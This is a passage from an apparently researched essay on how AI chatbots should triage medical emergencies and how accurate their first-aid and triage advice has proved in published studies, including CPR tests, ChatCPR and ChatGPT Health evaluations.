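*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter that teaches doctors to reason with probabilities, advises ordering a test only if the result could change what the doctor does next. Likewise, the system gains nothing by asking a question if every possible answer would leave the probability on the same side of the threshold. Pauker and Kassirer's model has two thresholds when a test is available. A chatbot using this model would give self-care advice below the lower threshold, refer at once above the upper one, and ask a question only between the two. The delay must also do less harm than the error it may prevent.

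Suppose that 2% of people who report vague stomach pain, as in the earlier example, have an emergency (this section's numbers are again invented). With a threshold of 1%, the system would have to send all of them to hospital. If it first asks about warning signs, such as sudden severe pain or vomiting blood, suppose that 90% of those with an emergency answer yes, as do 10% of the others. A yes raises the probability of an emergency to about 16% and a no lowers it to about 0.2%, so the answer changes the advice. Out of 1,000 people, the system then sends 98 to hospital unnecessarily instead of 980, but it misses two emergencies. If a missed emergency counts as 99 units of harm and an unnecessary trip as 1, asking reduces the total from 980 to 296. For most stomach pain, the extra minute spent asking adds little harm.

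This calculation assumes that everyone answers, but many conversations with an AI end after one reply. If half of the 1,000 people never write back, ten people with emergencies get no advice and the total cost rises to 1,138, which is worse than sending everyone to hospital. The system can avoid most of this loss by listing the warning signs in its first reply with the instruction "Call an ambulance if you have any of these", so that people who never write back still have the advice they need.

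If a person is unresponsive, the system should tell the user to call an ambulance before asking any questions, because the person needs one whether or not they are breathing. Asking first could delay CPR, and every minute without it matters in a cardiac arrest. After the instruction to call, the system can ask whether the person is breathing normally, to determine whether they need CPR or the recovery position, or it can give instructions for both cases.

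Current models often fail to ask questions they should. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, gave 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, messages that revealed a patient's situation bit by bit. When the right step was to ask for more information, the models did so only 19% of the time. A short instruction to be safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%, but also made the models less likely to advise people with mild cases to stay at home. Most often, the models recommended a non-urgent appointment before they had enough information to choose.

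Hua and colleagues also quote GPT-5.5's reply to "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" from May 2026. It starts with advice to lie down and sip water, then lists more than a dozen reasons to call 911, gives possible causes, and ends with four questions. Hua and colleagues would have preferred targeted questions with brief safety precautions. Their test probably undervalues the list of reasons to call 911, because its cases rest on the assumption that patients go on to supply the missing details. But they are right about the layout, since a dizzy person may stop reading before reaching the questions.

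The best questions are about facts that users don't realise are relevant. In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the family physician Kenny Lin argues that chatbots need to get much better at drawing these out. A woman with pain on one side of her lower abdomen may not think to mention that her period is late, a possible sign of an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding.

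### Referral, with or without instructions

Referral alone has the advantage of being short and hard to get wrong. It puts the user in touch with a call handler, who can hear the patient, ask follow-up questions and send an ambulance. If the AI system's first-aid instructions are unreliable, leaving them out also removes a source of harm.

However, some emergencies, such as choking and low blood sugar, need action before the emergency call. It can also take minutes for a call to lead to any first aid, as in some simulated calls in Valencia. Some people also don't act on a referral. Lewis and colleagues found that about 30% of the callers whom NHS 111 told to go to an emergency department did not attend one within 48 hours.

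Adding instructions to a referral gives the helper something useful to do, but reading them can delay the emergency call, and they may conflict with the call handler's advice. A system can reduce both problems by putting the call first, giving only the steps for the next minute or two, and telling the helper to follow the call handler if the advice differs. With those precautions, referral with instructions seems the better default for named emergencies where a bystander can do something, provided the instructions are correct. For a suspected stroke, the reply can be little more than the referral.

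### Hand-over

A hand-over would most help a child alone with a collapsed grandparent, or anyone too frightened to find the keypad.

When the system mistakenly tells users to call the emergency service, most can see that nobody is dying and will decide not to call. If the system places the call itself, its false alarms go straight to the emergency service. In the invented example, that would mean 99,000 false calls for every million queries. The call handler might also send the ambulance to the wrong place, since the system may not know where the patient is.

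Hand-over needs a higher threshold than referral because a false automatic call occupies a call handler and perhaps an ambulance crew. If such a call does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary referral, and a miss still counts as 99 units of harm, the formula raises the threshold from 1% to 10/109, or about 9%. The right figure is probably higher still, because many people would call after a referral anyway, and an automatic call would save them only a few seconds.

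A button that dials the emergency number with one tap avoids most of these problems, because the user still decides whether to call. Fully automatic calls make more sense when the user has asked for one or has stopped responding after describing something serious. People with suicidal thoughts may also avoid telling a chatbot anything if they expect it to call someone without their consent. Offering to connect them to a crisis line leaves them in control. The case for acting without consent is much stronger when someone has already taken an overdose, because they are in immediate danger, but the system would need to know where they are.

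### Abstention

Declining to answer makes sense if the AI's answer is likely to be worse than what the user would otherwise find. On a search page, leaving out the AI summary might put a resuscitation council's instructions at the top. That would be better for any condition the system often gets wrong.

Liability gives companies another, less admirable reason to abstain. If a patient dies after a chatbot gives a wrong instruction, the transcript is evidence against the company, whereas it is much harder to show that the company had any part in the death if the chatbot declined to answer. A company that counts only the harm it might have to pay for will therefore abstain too often, whatever the local law.

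But silence also harms people. A user who gets no answer and does nothing is in the same position as one whose emergency the system missed, so the expected harm is again p × C_miss, though it falls on the user instead of the company. A user who keeps looking may land on a video that teaches an outdated method, and someone using a voice assistant with wet or bloody hands can't fall back on a list of links. At minimum, a system that won't give medical advice should give the emergency number, which makes its reply a referral.

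### Four hard cases

Some users in remote villages have no ambulance to call. Telling them to ring one wastes time and may suggest that nothing else can be done. The system should ask what help is within reach, such as a clinic, a nurse or a neighbour with a truck, and give first-aid instructions, since there may be no call handler to supply them. The longer and harder the journey to help, the stronger the reason for advising it should be. An hour in a neighbour's truck is a small burden if the pain turns out to be indigestion, but two days on the road with a sick child is a much greater one.

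A user may also refuse to call emergency services. A father who has had a tight chest since breakfast may not want a fuss, and an American may fear the bill. That fear is reasonable, and a system that told the user not to worry about the money would be misleading them. Elevance Health Public Policy Institute's *Emergency Ground Ambulance Costs* (2026) reports that 44% to 51% of the emergency ambulance rides in Elevance's claims were outside the patient's insurance network in each year from 2012 to 2025. Patients may have to pay whatever the insurer doesn't for these rides. No federal law protects them from these bills, and only 24 states had their own laws as of June 2026.

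When a user has refused twice to call 911, the system should give the reason for calling once more, in plain words, and then offer the next best option. For chest pain, that might be having someone else drive them to hospital straight away. Some users who would have agreed to call will take the alternative instead, but repeating "call 911" is likely to end the conversation. The system should also consider whether the person's condition is causing the refusal, since low blood sugar or a head injury can make someone confused and stubborn. In that case, it should ask whether anyone else is in the house.

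Some users cannot speak, for example because they are choking, have had a stroke or are hiding from a violent partner. Telling them to call and explain what is happening does not help. Only some emergency services accept text messages, so the system needs to know whether the user's local service does. The case for hand-over to emergency services is strongest here, because the system could pass on the user's typed words and location. If hand-over is not available, someone choking alone should still ring and leave the line open, then try to reach another person.

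A student revising for an exam may type "what to do if he is not breathing". *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) describes a rule its annotators used to label messages by urgency. They first decided whether a message described active symptoms, and applied the severity rules only if it did. Requests for general knowledge typically got the lowest urgency level. The rule works when a message makes its purpose clear, but the student's query doesn't, and a wrong guess could be fatal.

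The system can handle both cases by starting with "If this is happening now, call 999" and then giving the steps for CPR, which also answer the student's question. In a false alarm, the student only has to read one extra line, so C_false is close to zero and even a tiny chance of a real emergency justifies including it. Automatically calling an ambulance based on the same message would require a far higher probability of an emergency.

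### Two first replies

Suppose a user in Britain writes: "Dad's collapsed and won't wake up, he's making snoring noises." A good first reply might be:

> **Call 999 now and put the phone on speaker.** Say that he won't wake up and is making snoring noises.
>
> Lay him flat on his back. Gasping or the odd snort is not normal breathing. If he isn't breathing normally, or you aren't sure, push hard and fast in the middle of his chest and don't stop.
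>
> If the call handler tells you something different, do what they say. If anyone else is there, send them for a defibrillator.

The reply contains no questions because every answer would lead to the same emergency call. It addresses the snoring, which people easily mistake for normal breathing, and leaves the depth and rate of compressions to the call handler.

Now suppose that a woman in Britain writes: "My stomach's been hurting a bit since lunch, what should I do?" Here the advice on wording pulls in two directions. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, rewards replies that list urgent warning signs at the start, but it also penalises alarmism about minor symptoms. A short list with clear conditions can satisfy both:

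> Mild stomach pain after a meal usually passes. **Call 999 or go to A&E now if** the pain is sudden or severe, you faint, you vomit blood, your poo is black or bloody, or you have chest pain or trouble breathing. If none of those apply, rest and take small sips of water for now. Where is the pain, and could you be pregnant?

The user still knows what to do and when to worry if she closes the page at this point. If she writes back that the pain is low on one side and her period is two weeks late, the system should tell her to go to A&E now.

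## How accurate are AI first-aid instructions?

Adding first-aid instructions to a referral is a good default only if the instructions are correct. Most researchers who have checked this ask a chatbot what to do in a named emergency and compare its reply with official guidelines. They rarely watch anyone follow the advice, so their results describe the text of the answer, not its effect on a patient.

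### The tests of 2023

*Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants* (Murk, Goralnick and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 test in which Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana were each asked eight spoken questions about CPR. Only 19 of the 32 replies were related to CPR. Among the others, one was about a film called *CPR* and another linked to Colorado Public Radio, according to Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Limitations to CPR Directions Given by Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants*. Nine of the 32 replies suggested calling the emergency services. Only four gave CPR instructions aloud, which matters because a helper can't read a screen while doing chest compressions.

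Murk and colleagues also typed the eight questions into ChatGPT 3.5. It did much better than the assistants, giving relevant information every time and CPR instructions for six of the eight questions. Across all five products, though, the CPR instructions often lacked detail. Of the 17 replies that contained any, 12 described where to put the hands, 8 how deep to press and 6 how fast.

In *Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Chatbots Fail to Generate Guideline-Consistent Content on Resuscitation*, Birkun and Gautam (2023) asked Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard "What to do if someone is not breathing?" 20 times each and marked the replies against a checklist from the 2021 British guidelines. On average, 9.5% of Bing's replies and 11.4% of Bard's fully met a given checklist item. The replies usually left out the depth and rate of compressions, as well as the instructions to start early, keep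 going and send for a defibrillator. Eleven of Bard's 20 replies also contained invented guidance that sounded plausible but made no sense.

Bing did no better when it had to hold a conversation. *Analysis of performance of the new Bing chatbot*, a set of test data from May 2023, describes a role-play in which the chatbot acted as an emergency call handler and a researcher typed "My husband collapsed." In one version, the researcher was unsure whether the husband was breathing. *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that in five of ten runs of that version, Bing failed to ask for the address, which a call handler needs to send an ambulance.

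The same systematic review describes a test of Bing's first-aid advice for a heart attack. Birkun and Gautam found incorrect advice in 5 of 20 replies for the United States, 5 of 20 for the Gambia and 9 of 20 for India. With so few replies per country, the higher figure for India could be due to chance.

### A review of 19 studies

*Generative artificial intelligence as a source of advice on resuscitation* (Birkun, 2025) reviewed 19 studies. Seventeen tested written answers, one tested spoken conversation and one tested generated video. All but two of the studies (89.5%) reported flaws. Eleven (57.9%) found incomplete instructions, and the same number found inaccurate ones. Seven (36.8%) found superfluous advice that was irrelevant or potentially harmful. In three (15.8%), the system failed to produce the content the researchers requested.

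The 89.5% is a share of studies, so it doesn't measure how likely a particular answer is to be wrong. A study with one bad reply out of fifty counts the same as each of the studies Birkun found in which every reply was bad.

The methods also differ too much for a meaningful average. For example, *Large Language Models in Cardiology* describes a study by Scquizzato and colleagues in which people rated ChatGPT 3.5's answers about cardiac arrest and CPR at 4.3 out of 5. Bing and Bard, from the same period, met about a tenth of the items on a checklist. Some of the gap may come from the models, but people giving an overall rating will also tolerate omissions, such as a missing compression depth, that would lower a checklist score. In Scquizzato's study, laypeople rated the answers' overall value at 4.6 and professionals at 4.0, so the people who most need the advice may be the least able to notice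 what it lacks.

Birkun says he led four of the 19 studies, and he criticises other researchers for playing down errors in their own data. He may therefore be strict about what counts as a flaw, although the other 15 studies are other people's work. A bigger limitation is that the review stops in 2025, so every model in it is at least a year old.

### Exams and written instructions

AI models do very well on first-aid exams. *A comparative analysis of the performance of large language models* (Bulut, Akkan Öz and colleagues, 2025) tested four models in January 2025 on the 25 multiple-choice questions of an American Heart Association life-support exam, repeating each question on three days. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 answered every question correctly on all three days. Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 each did so for 24 questions.

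Multiple-choice exams include the right answer among the options, but a model answering a user's question has to decide what to include, in what order and how much to say. *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources*, published in October 2026, tested three newer models, Gemini 3.1, ChatGPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, on medical emergencies in dental practices. Their accuracy was high overall but still lower on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, and it also varied with the language of the question.

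Aqavil-Jahromi, Eftekhari and colleagues (2025) used life-support scenarios instead of exam questions in *Evaluation of correctness and reliability of GPT, Bard, and Bing chatbots' responses*. Bulut and colleagues cite that study as evidence that chatbots differ significantly in accuracy and reliability. Their own study could hardly have revealed such differences, because the chatbots they tested had near-perfect exam scores.

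### Children's emergencies

The gap between exams and written answers is widest in a study of life support for children. In *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Pediatric Emergencies*, Kular and Kumar (2025) put 13 questions to GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on two devices each. Two raters compared the 52 replies with the American Heart Association's 2020 guidelines without knowing which model had written them. Only three replies conformed fully, and two of those came from GPT-4o, the model that got full marks in the exam.

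However, most of the faults were omissions, and many would make no difference to a parent. The questions included professional topics such as the chain of survival inside a hospital and the procedure for healthcare providers. Replies lost marks for not mentioning that some hospital beds have a CPR mode that stiffens the mattress. One reply gave a dose of intravenous adrenaline 100 times too high, which would be dangerous if a junior doctor relied on it but is irrelevant to a parent giving first aid at home.

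Some errors could mislead a parent. One GPT-4o reply included a pulse check before CPR, which the guidelines tell untrained helpers to skip because it wastes time. Three replies gave the old rate for a child's rescue breaths, one every three to five seconds. The 2020 guidelines had changed it to one every two to three seconds.

Some of the scoring was harsh. When a reply said that untrained bystanders may give compressions without breaths, Kular and Kumar counted that statement as a hallucination, though the American Heart Association itself recommends compressions alone for a child when the bystander can't or won't give breaths. The very low share of fully correct replies is therefore a poor measure of how often the replies would mislead a parent.

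More worryingly, GPT-4o's answers to the same questions got noticeably different marks on two devices, with only slight agreement between the two sets of marks for following the guidelines. One reply about choking was complete, but the other left out the warning against sweeping a finger blindly around the child's mouth, which can push the object further in.

### ChatGPT against Claude

*Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management* (West, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five emergencies: drowning, an animal bite, an opioid overdose, a lightning strike and frostbite. Each model answered each case three times. One researcher scored the replies from 0 (wrong or harmful) to 2 (fully correct) against the American Red Cross guidelines.

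Claude scored 2.0 for first-aid accuracy and GPT-4o scored 1.5. GPT-4o did not recommend naloxone for the opioid overdose, and it was vague about getting to shelter after the lightning strike, when the next strike can hit the helper. Claude also scored higher for consistency, 2.0 to 1.6.

These results are a poor basis for ranking the models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the first drafts of the cases and nobody checked the single scorer's marks. West and colleagues report average safety scores of 2.0 for Claude and 1.9 for GPT-4o, but both models received the same five scores, so the difference is only due to rounding.

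Both models also got full marks for advising when to get professional help, but the researchers had told them to answer as experts in first aid and emergency medicine and had asked them directly when to seek help. Someone in an emergency is unlikely to do either.

### ChatCPR

ChatCPR is an AI agent that coaches a bystander through CPR. Researchers at the University of California San Diego and several other institutions developed it and published their study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2026. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes the work in three stages.

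The researchers first tested general models on simulated emergencies, such as drowning and collapse during a jog, in patients from toddlers to older adults. They scored the instructions against two checklists. The basic one covered points such as where to press on the chest and how fast. The advanced one covered what gives the patient the best chance, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions so that the heart can refill. On average, the models met 90% of the basic criteria, from 79% for Gemini to 97% for Grok and Claude. They met 70% of the advanced criteria, from 61% for Llama to 75% for ChatGPT.

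UC San Diego names the six models but not their versions. The sixth, Mixtral, dates from 2023, so at least one of the models was old by publication, and the averages may understate what the best chatbots of 2026 could do.

The researchers then built ChatCPR from 911 call handlers' training materials and evidence on good CPR. They revised it repeatedly to fix the failures they had seen in the general models. According to MedCity News' *ChatGPT Wants to Improve Your Health — ChatCPR Might Actually Save Your Life*, they chose a relatively small and weak language model and relied on careful design and specialist material. A model of that size might eventually run offline on a phone. They have released the prompts and the rest of the system for anyone to use.

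If a weak model can get full marks with good instructions, the stronger models probably leave steps out because their instructions didn't specify which ones a CPR coach must always include, not because they lack the knowledge.

In the last stage, the researchers compared ChatCPR's instructions with the CPR instructions that call handlers gave in 12 publicly available recordings of real 911 calls. The graders did not know which instructions came from ChatCPR.

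| | Basic criteria met | Advanced criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| General models, simulated emergencies | 90% | 70% |
| ChatCPR, the same simulated emergencies | 100% | 100% |
| Call handlers, 12 recorded calls | 85% | 63% |
| ChatCPR, the same 12 calls | 100% | 99% |

ChatCPR's perfect score in the simulations is weak evidence, because the researchers designed it to correct the failures those simulations exposed. The recorded calls were a fairer test, and ChatCPR beat the call handler in every one. John Ayers, one of the study's leaders, writes in Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR* that its only error was asking about responsiveness and breathing in the wrong order in one call. Call handlers trailed ChatCPR most on checking whether the patient was awake, explaining how to begin compressions, and saying how deep and fast compressions should be. Among the advanced criteria, they often failed to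 mention the defibrillator and the need to let the chest rise.

The general models also averaged higher than the call handlers, but the models were tested in simulations, while the call handlers were dealing with real people.

### What the recorded calls cannot show

The ChatCPR test used recorded calls, so it cannot support UC San Diego's headline that ChatCPR outperformed call handlers at guiding a resuscitation. The recorded callers were responding to the call handlers, and nobody knows whether they would have understood ChatCPR, argued with it or hung up. They might also have carried out a correct instruction badly, as happened in the staged calls in Valencia.

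A checklist of instructions also doesn't measure delay. Ayers writes that American call handlers need about 75 seconds to recognise a cardiac arrest and that compressions start nearly three minutes into the call. A coach that gave every instruction perfectly but had the caller start compressions a minute later would still score 100%, even though more of its patients would die.

Identifying cardiac arrest is the hardest part of a call handler's job, but these 12 calls barely tested it because the call handler had already given CPR instructions in all of them. The calls can't show whether ChatCPR would catch the arrests that call handlers miss, or how often it would tell a caller to start CPR on someone who had only fainted.

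Call handlers must also get an address, send the ambulance and keep a terrified caller doing CPR. A handler who never mentions letting the chest rise may have forgotten, or may have decided that the caller could not take in any more, but loses the same marks on the checklist either way. The checklist also favours ChatCPR, because the researchers built the system to deliver the kind of guideline steps that the checklist counts.

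Twelve calls are enough to show that call handlers often leave out recommended instructions and that software can supply them. The researchers next want trials of ChatCPR in real emergencies, and they present it as support for call handlers rather than a replacement.

### Newer models

In June 2026, Lv, Bao and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5, which appear to be the newest general models in any published test of first-aid answers (*Evaluating large language models for myocardial infarction public health education*, 2026). Each model answered 25 questions about heart attacks, and two cardiologists judged the answers against American and European guidelines.

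| | Correct | Incomplete | Incorrect | Potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 17 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

Most of the questions were about causes, tests and recovery. Only three were about what to do during a heart attack, so the three models gave nine replies on first aid. Lv and colleagues report that the potentially harmful content was in the first-aid answers, so as many as four of those nine may have been harmful. The models had added steps for other emergencies, including severe bleeding, spinal injury, choking and anaphylaxis. Lv and colleagues worry that these steps would distract people from resting and calling an ambulance.

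The wording of one question may explain much of this. The question is about what first aid a family member or bystander can give while waiting for an ambulance, and as printed it doesn't mention a heart attack. Lv and colleagues write that they applied the keyword "heart attack" to every question, but they also report submitting the questions word for word, each in a new chat. If a model is told only that an ambulance is on its way, it is right to cover bleeding and choking. The wording can't explain everything, because ChatGPT gave two potentially harmful replies and at least one must have been to a different question.

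Some of the errors would not affect a helper at all. Several replies described aspirin as dissolving a blood clot, when it stops the clot from growing. Someone who chews an aspirin gets the same benefit with either explanation.

No published test appears to cover first-aid instructions from a general model released in the second half of 2026. *HandsOnAid* (Salvi, Muna and Mushfique, 2026) comes closest, but it used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and two other large models, in November 2026, only as graders. All four caught all six dangerous instructions that the researchers had planted. The graders had a reference answer, so this result does not show that they would write safe instructions themselves.

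The researchers graded answers from a far weaker model, a version of Google's Gemma 2B, a small model from 2024, that they had trained on first-aid questions for use on a phone with no signal. Its best version averaged 2.51 out of 5 on 41 questions and never earned full marks. When a forearm wound was still bleeding after ten minutes of firm pressure, the trained model without retrieval advised pressing for another 10 to 20 minutes and did not mention a tourniquet. For a conscious adult who was choking, it advised CPR as the first step.

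Salvi and colleagues' scoring of choking answers also shows how much "accurate" depends on the guideline. They used the Australian and New Zealand guidelines, which call for back blows followed by chest thrusts. They classed any answer that recommended abdominal thrusts as dangerous and gave it at most 1 out of 5, even though British, European and American guidelines all recommend those thrusts for adults if back blows fail. The medical professional who reviewed the reference answers gave them 4 out of 5 for accuracy, so even those were open to dispute.

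### Which errors matter most

Scores like these usually combine serious and minor mistakes. On a checklist of ten equally weighted items, a reply that leaves out calling an ambulance scores 90%, the same as one that leaves out letting the chest rise. Sorting errors by the harm they could do to the patient is more useful.

| Error | Example | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No call to the emergency services | 23 of the 32 voice-assistant replies in 2023 did not suggest one | No ambulance comes, and no call handler can correct other mistakes |
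| Wrong action | Starting CPR on a conscious adult who is choking | The patient gets the wrong treatment while the airway stays blocked |
| Harmful extra | Steps for a spinal injury in an answer about a heart attack | The helper loses time or does something dangerous |
| Omitted refinement | No mention of letting the chest rise between compressions | CPR works less well |

Failing to tell the user to call the emergency services is usually the worst of these errors, because a call handler can correct most of the others once somebody rings. Older models often made this error. Kular and Kumar cite a test of ChatGPT on children's emergencies in which it advised calling the emergency services in only 54% of cases. Newer models may well be better, judging by GPT-5.5's long reply to the dizzy user. But the 2026 studies don't report how often replies to a named emergency leave out this advice, though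 it would be easy to count.

A missing step can do as much damage as a wrong one. Telling someone to keep pressing on a wound when pressure has already failed counts as an omission, but the patient may bleed to death. GPT-4o's failure to mention naloxone could be fatal if there is some in the house. Otherwise, the omission matters little as long as the reply covers calling an ambulance and the patient's breathing.

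Graders can easily overlook harmful additions to an answer when their checklist covers only the required steps. A long answer can include every step and still make the most important instruction hard to find. In the test of children's emergencies that Kular and Kumar cite, the advice in 13.6% of cases included advanced life-support techniques, which parents have neither the training nor the equipment to carry out.

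Missing detail is probably the most commonly reported flaw. In Kular and Kumar's study, 31 of the 52 replies gave advice that followed the guidelines but lacked detail. Leaving out the depth of chest compressions does little harm if the user is already on the phone to a call handler, but it could kill the patient if the user has no signal or no ambulance service.

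## Do AI systems recognise an emergency the user has not named?

When a user describes symptoms without seeing the danger, the system has to recognise the emergency from the description. If it tells them to book an appointment instead, correct first-aid instructions won't help them. The best-known test of this is Mount Sinai's study of ChatGPT Health, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The test ran from 9 to 11 January 2026, starting two days after OpenAI launched the product.

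### How the test worked

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, from a sore throat to a worsening asthma attack. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added measurements such as blood tests, vital signs and examination findings. Three of the researchers, all physicians, independently used published guidelines to choose the right advice for each of the 60 versions: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Their choices agreed closely.

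Half of the vignettes had one correct disposition, and the other half were borderline and had two. For a suspected blood clot in the leg, for example, ChatGPT Health could correctly advise going to hospital at once or seeing a doctor within two days.

Each vignette had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race (white or Black) and gender (man or woman), whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the message mentioned an obstacle to care, such as having no insurance. That made 960 messages, each sent in a new conversation.

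Few patients would write such messages. They listed symptoms, history and test results under headings, with instructions for ChatGPT Health to use only that information and answer with a single letter from A to D. It had to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question. The table shows the results for the vignettes with one correct answer.

| Correct disposition | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
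|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B: doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 65% over-triage rate for patients who could stay at home includes even advice to see a doctor in the next few weeks, so it is less serious than it sounds. For one of these patients, a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, ChatGPT Health recommended something more urgent than watching it at home in 31 of 32 responses, and many doctors might do the same.

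Over-triage for these patients was 95% without measurements and 34% with them. People at home rarely have blood-test results, so the higher figure is probably closer to what users would have seen.

### The four vignettes behind the 52%

ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), each time telling the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All 64 responses came from four vignettes about two conditions. Of the 33 misses, 28 involved asthma and five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic.

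The asthma patient was 36, had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with measurements, the patient's blood carbon dioxide level was slightly high. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast enough to lower it, so a high level suggests they are tiring and may soon stop getting enough air. Ramaswamy and colleagues quote a response that identified this as an early warning sign, then discounted it because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences".

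The ketoacidosis patient was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes. ChatGPT Health correctly named "early or mild" ketoacidosis but treated it as something that could wait, although even a mild case needs emergency care. It made this mistake only when it was given test results, and it cited normal potassium and kidney function as reassuring. Given only the symptoms, it sent the patient to hospital all 16 times.

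ChatGPT Health seems to have weighed the reassuring signs against the worrying ones, which a nurse's telephone protocol is designed to prevent. Its stated confidence averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and it didn't predict which answers to the same vignette were wrong.

One of the journal's reviewers objected that the emergencies covered only two conditions and that the 16 variants barely affected the answers. On that view, the 64 responses amount to little more than four separate tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues had by then tried four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery). ChatGPT Health directed the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses.

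If the researchers had counted those emergencies with the first two, the under-triage rate would have been 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither number measures the share of real emergencies the product missed, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. OpenAI may also have updated the model before the extra test on 27 January.

### When relatives play symptoms down

In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health was four times as likely to depart from its usual recommendation when the query included a remark from family or friends. Its recommendation differed in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) without such a remark and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). This is larger than the fourfold increase because it compares responses to the same vignette, and the recommendation changed much more easily for some vignettes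 than for others.

Of the 40 recommendations that changed in these cases, 21 were less urgent than usual and 19 were more urgent. That is less clear-cut than the claim in eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* that the remarks made the tool "much more likely to suggest less urgent care." Only 3 of all 480 borderline responses fell below the lowest acceptable level of care. When the vignette had one correct answer, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark than without it, but the difference could easily be chance.

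The remarks therefore made the advice less stable, but there is little evidence that they made it dangerous. The finding still matters for someone like the father with a tight chest who doesn't want a fuss, because his case may well be borderline and his family may write the message.

The patient's race, gender and access to care had no statistically significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out a serious one. For Black patients, the odds of under-triage could have been anywhere from half to more than seven times those for white patients.

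### OpenAI's reply

According to Riddle (2026) in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, OpenAI disputed that the test reflected how people actually use ChatGPT. Medical Economics reports the more specific objection that OpenAI built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, while the researchers scored one reply to one message.

The company objects that the unusual format produced the bad results and that a longer conversation would lead to better triage. Researchers can check both claims.

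### The same cases in a different format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the first claim in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave one variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered the original prompt with a letter, and answered a version rewritten in a patient's own words both in free text and with a letter. The researchers ran each of these three formats twice.

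Two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then read the free-text answers and assigned each one a letter. The table shows how often the six models recommended the emergency department in the four vignettes that the 52% is based on.

| Vignette | Original prompt, letter | Patient's words, free text | Patient's words, letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
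| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage overall | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The table gives two numbers where the two AI judges disagreed. Under-triage was 35% in a fourth format, which kept the original wording but let the models answer freely.

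The models' answers cast doubt on whether the 50% confirms the original result. For the patient with only symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it. "Be seen today" falls between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", but the scale has no option between them. The judges chose the letter for 24 to 48 hours, which counted as a miss because only "now" was correct.

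A patient with no ketone strips who followed that advice would go straight to hospital, as the correct answer required. But a frightened patient may remember "be seen today" and forget the rest, a weakness that the scoring picked up by accident. Putting the reason for going to hospital first would be safer. The models could also have recommended the emergency department more firmly, since they chose it every time they had to answer the same message by picking a lettered option.

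Asking for a letter answer can also lower a model's score. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked five models to answer with a letter or in free text, 25 times in each format. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency letter but recommended emergency care every time in free text. GPT-5.2 was correct 4 times with letters and 25 times in free text. Both Claude models were correct every time in both formats.

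The first version of the paper argued that the format, not the models' ability, caused the failures. The researchers narrowed that conclusion after the full replication, in which free-text answers to patients' own words scored 79% across all 60 vignettes, slightly below the 82% for the original prompt.

### What the replication leaves open

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, and ran only one of the 16 variants. In that variant, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes. That one in four is the figure to compare with their 17%, but four answers are too few to say which system was better.

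Each format also produced new answers, so under-triage may have risen from 21% to 50% because the models gave different advice, because the judges scored similar advice differently, or both. The replication can't distinguish between these explanations.

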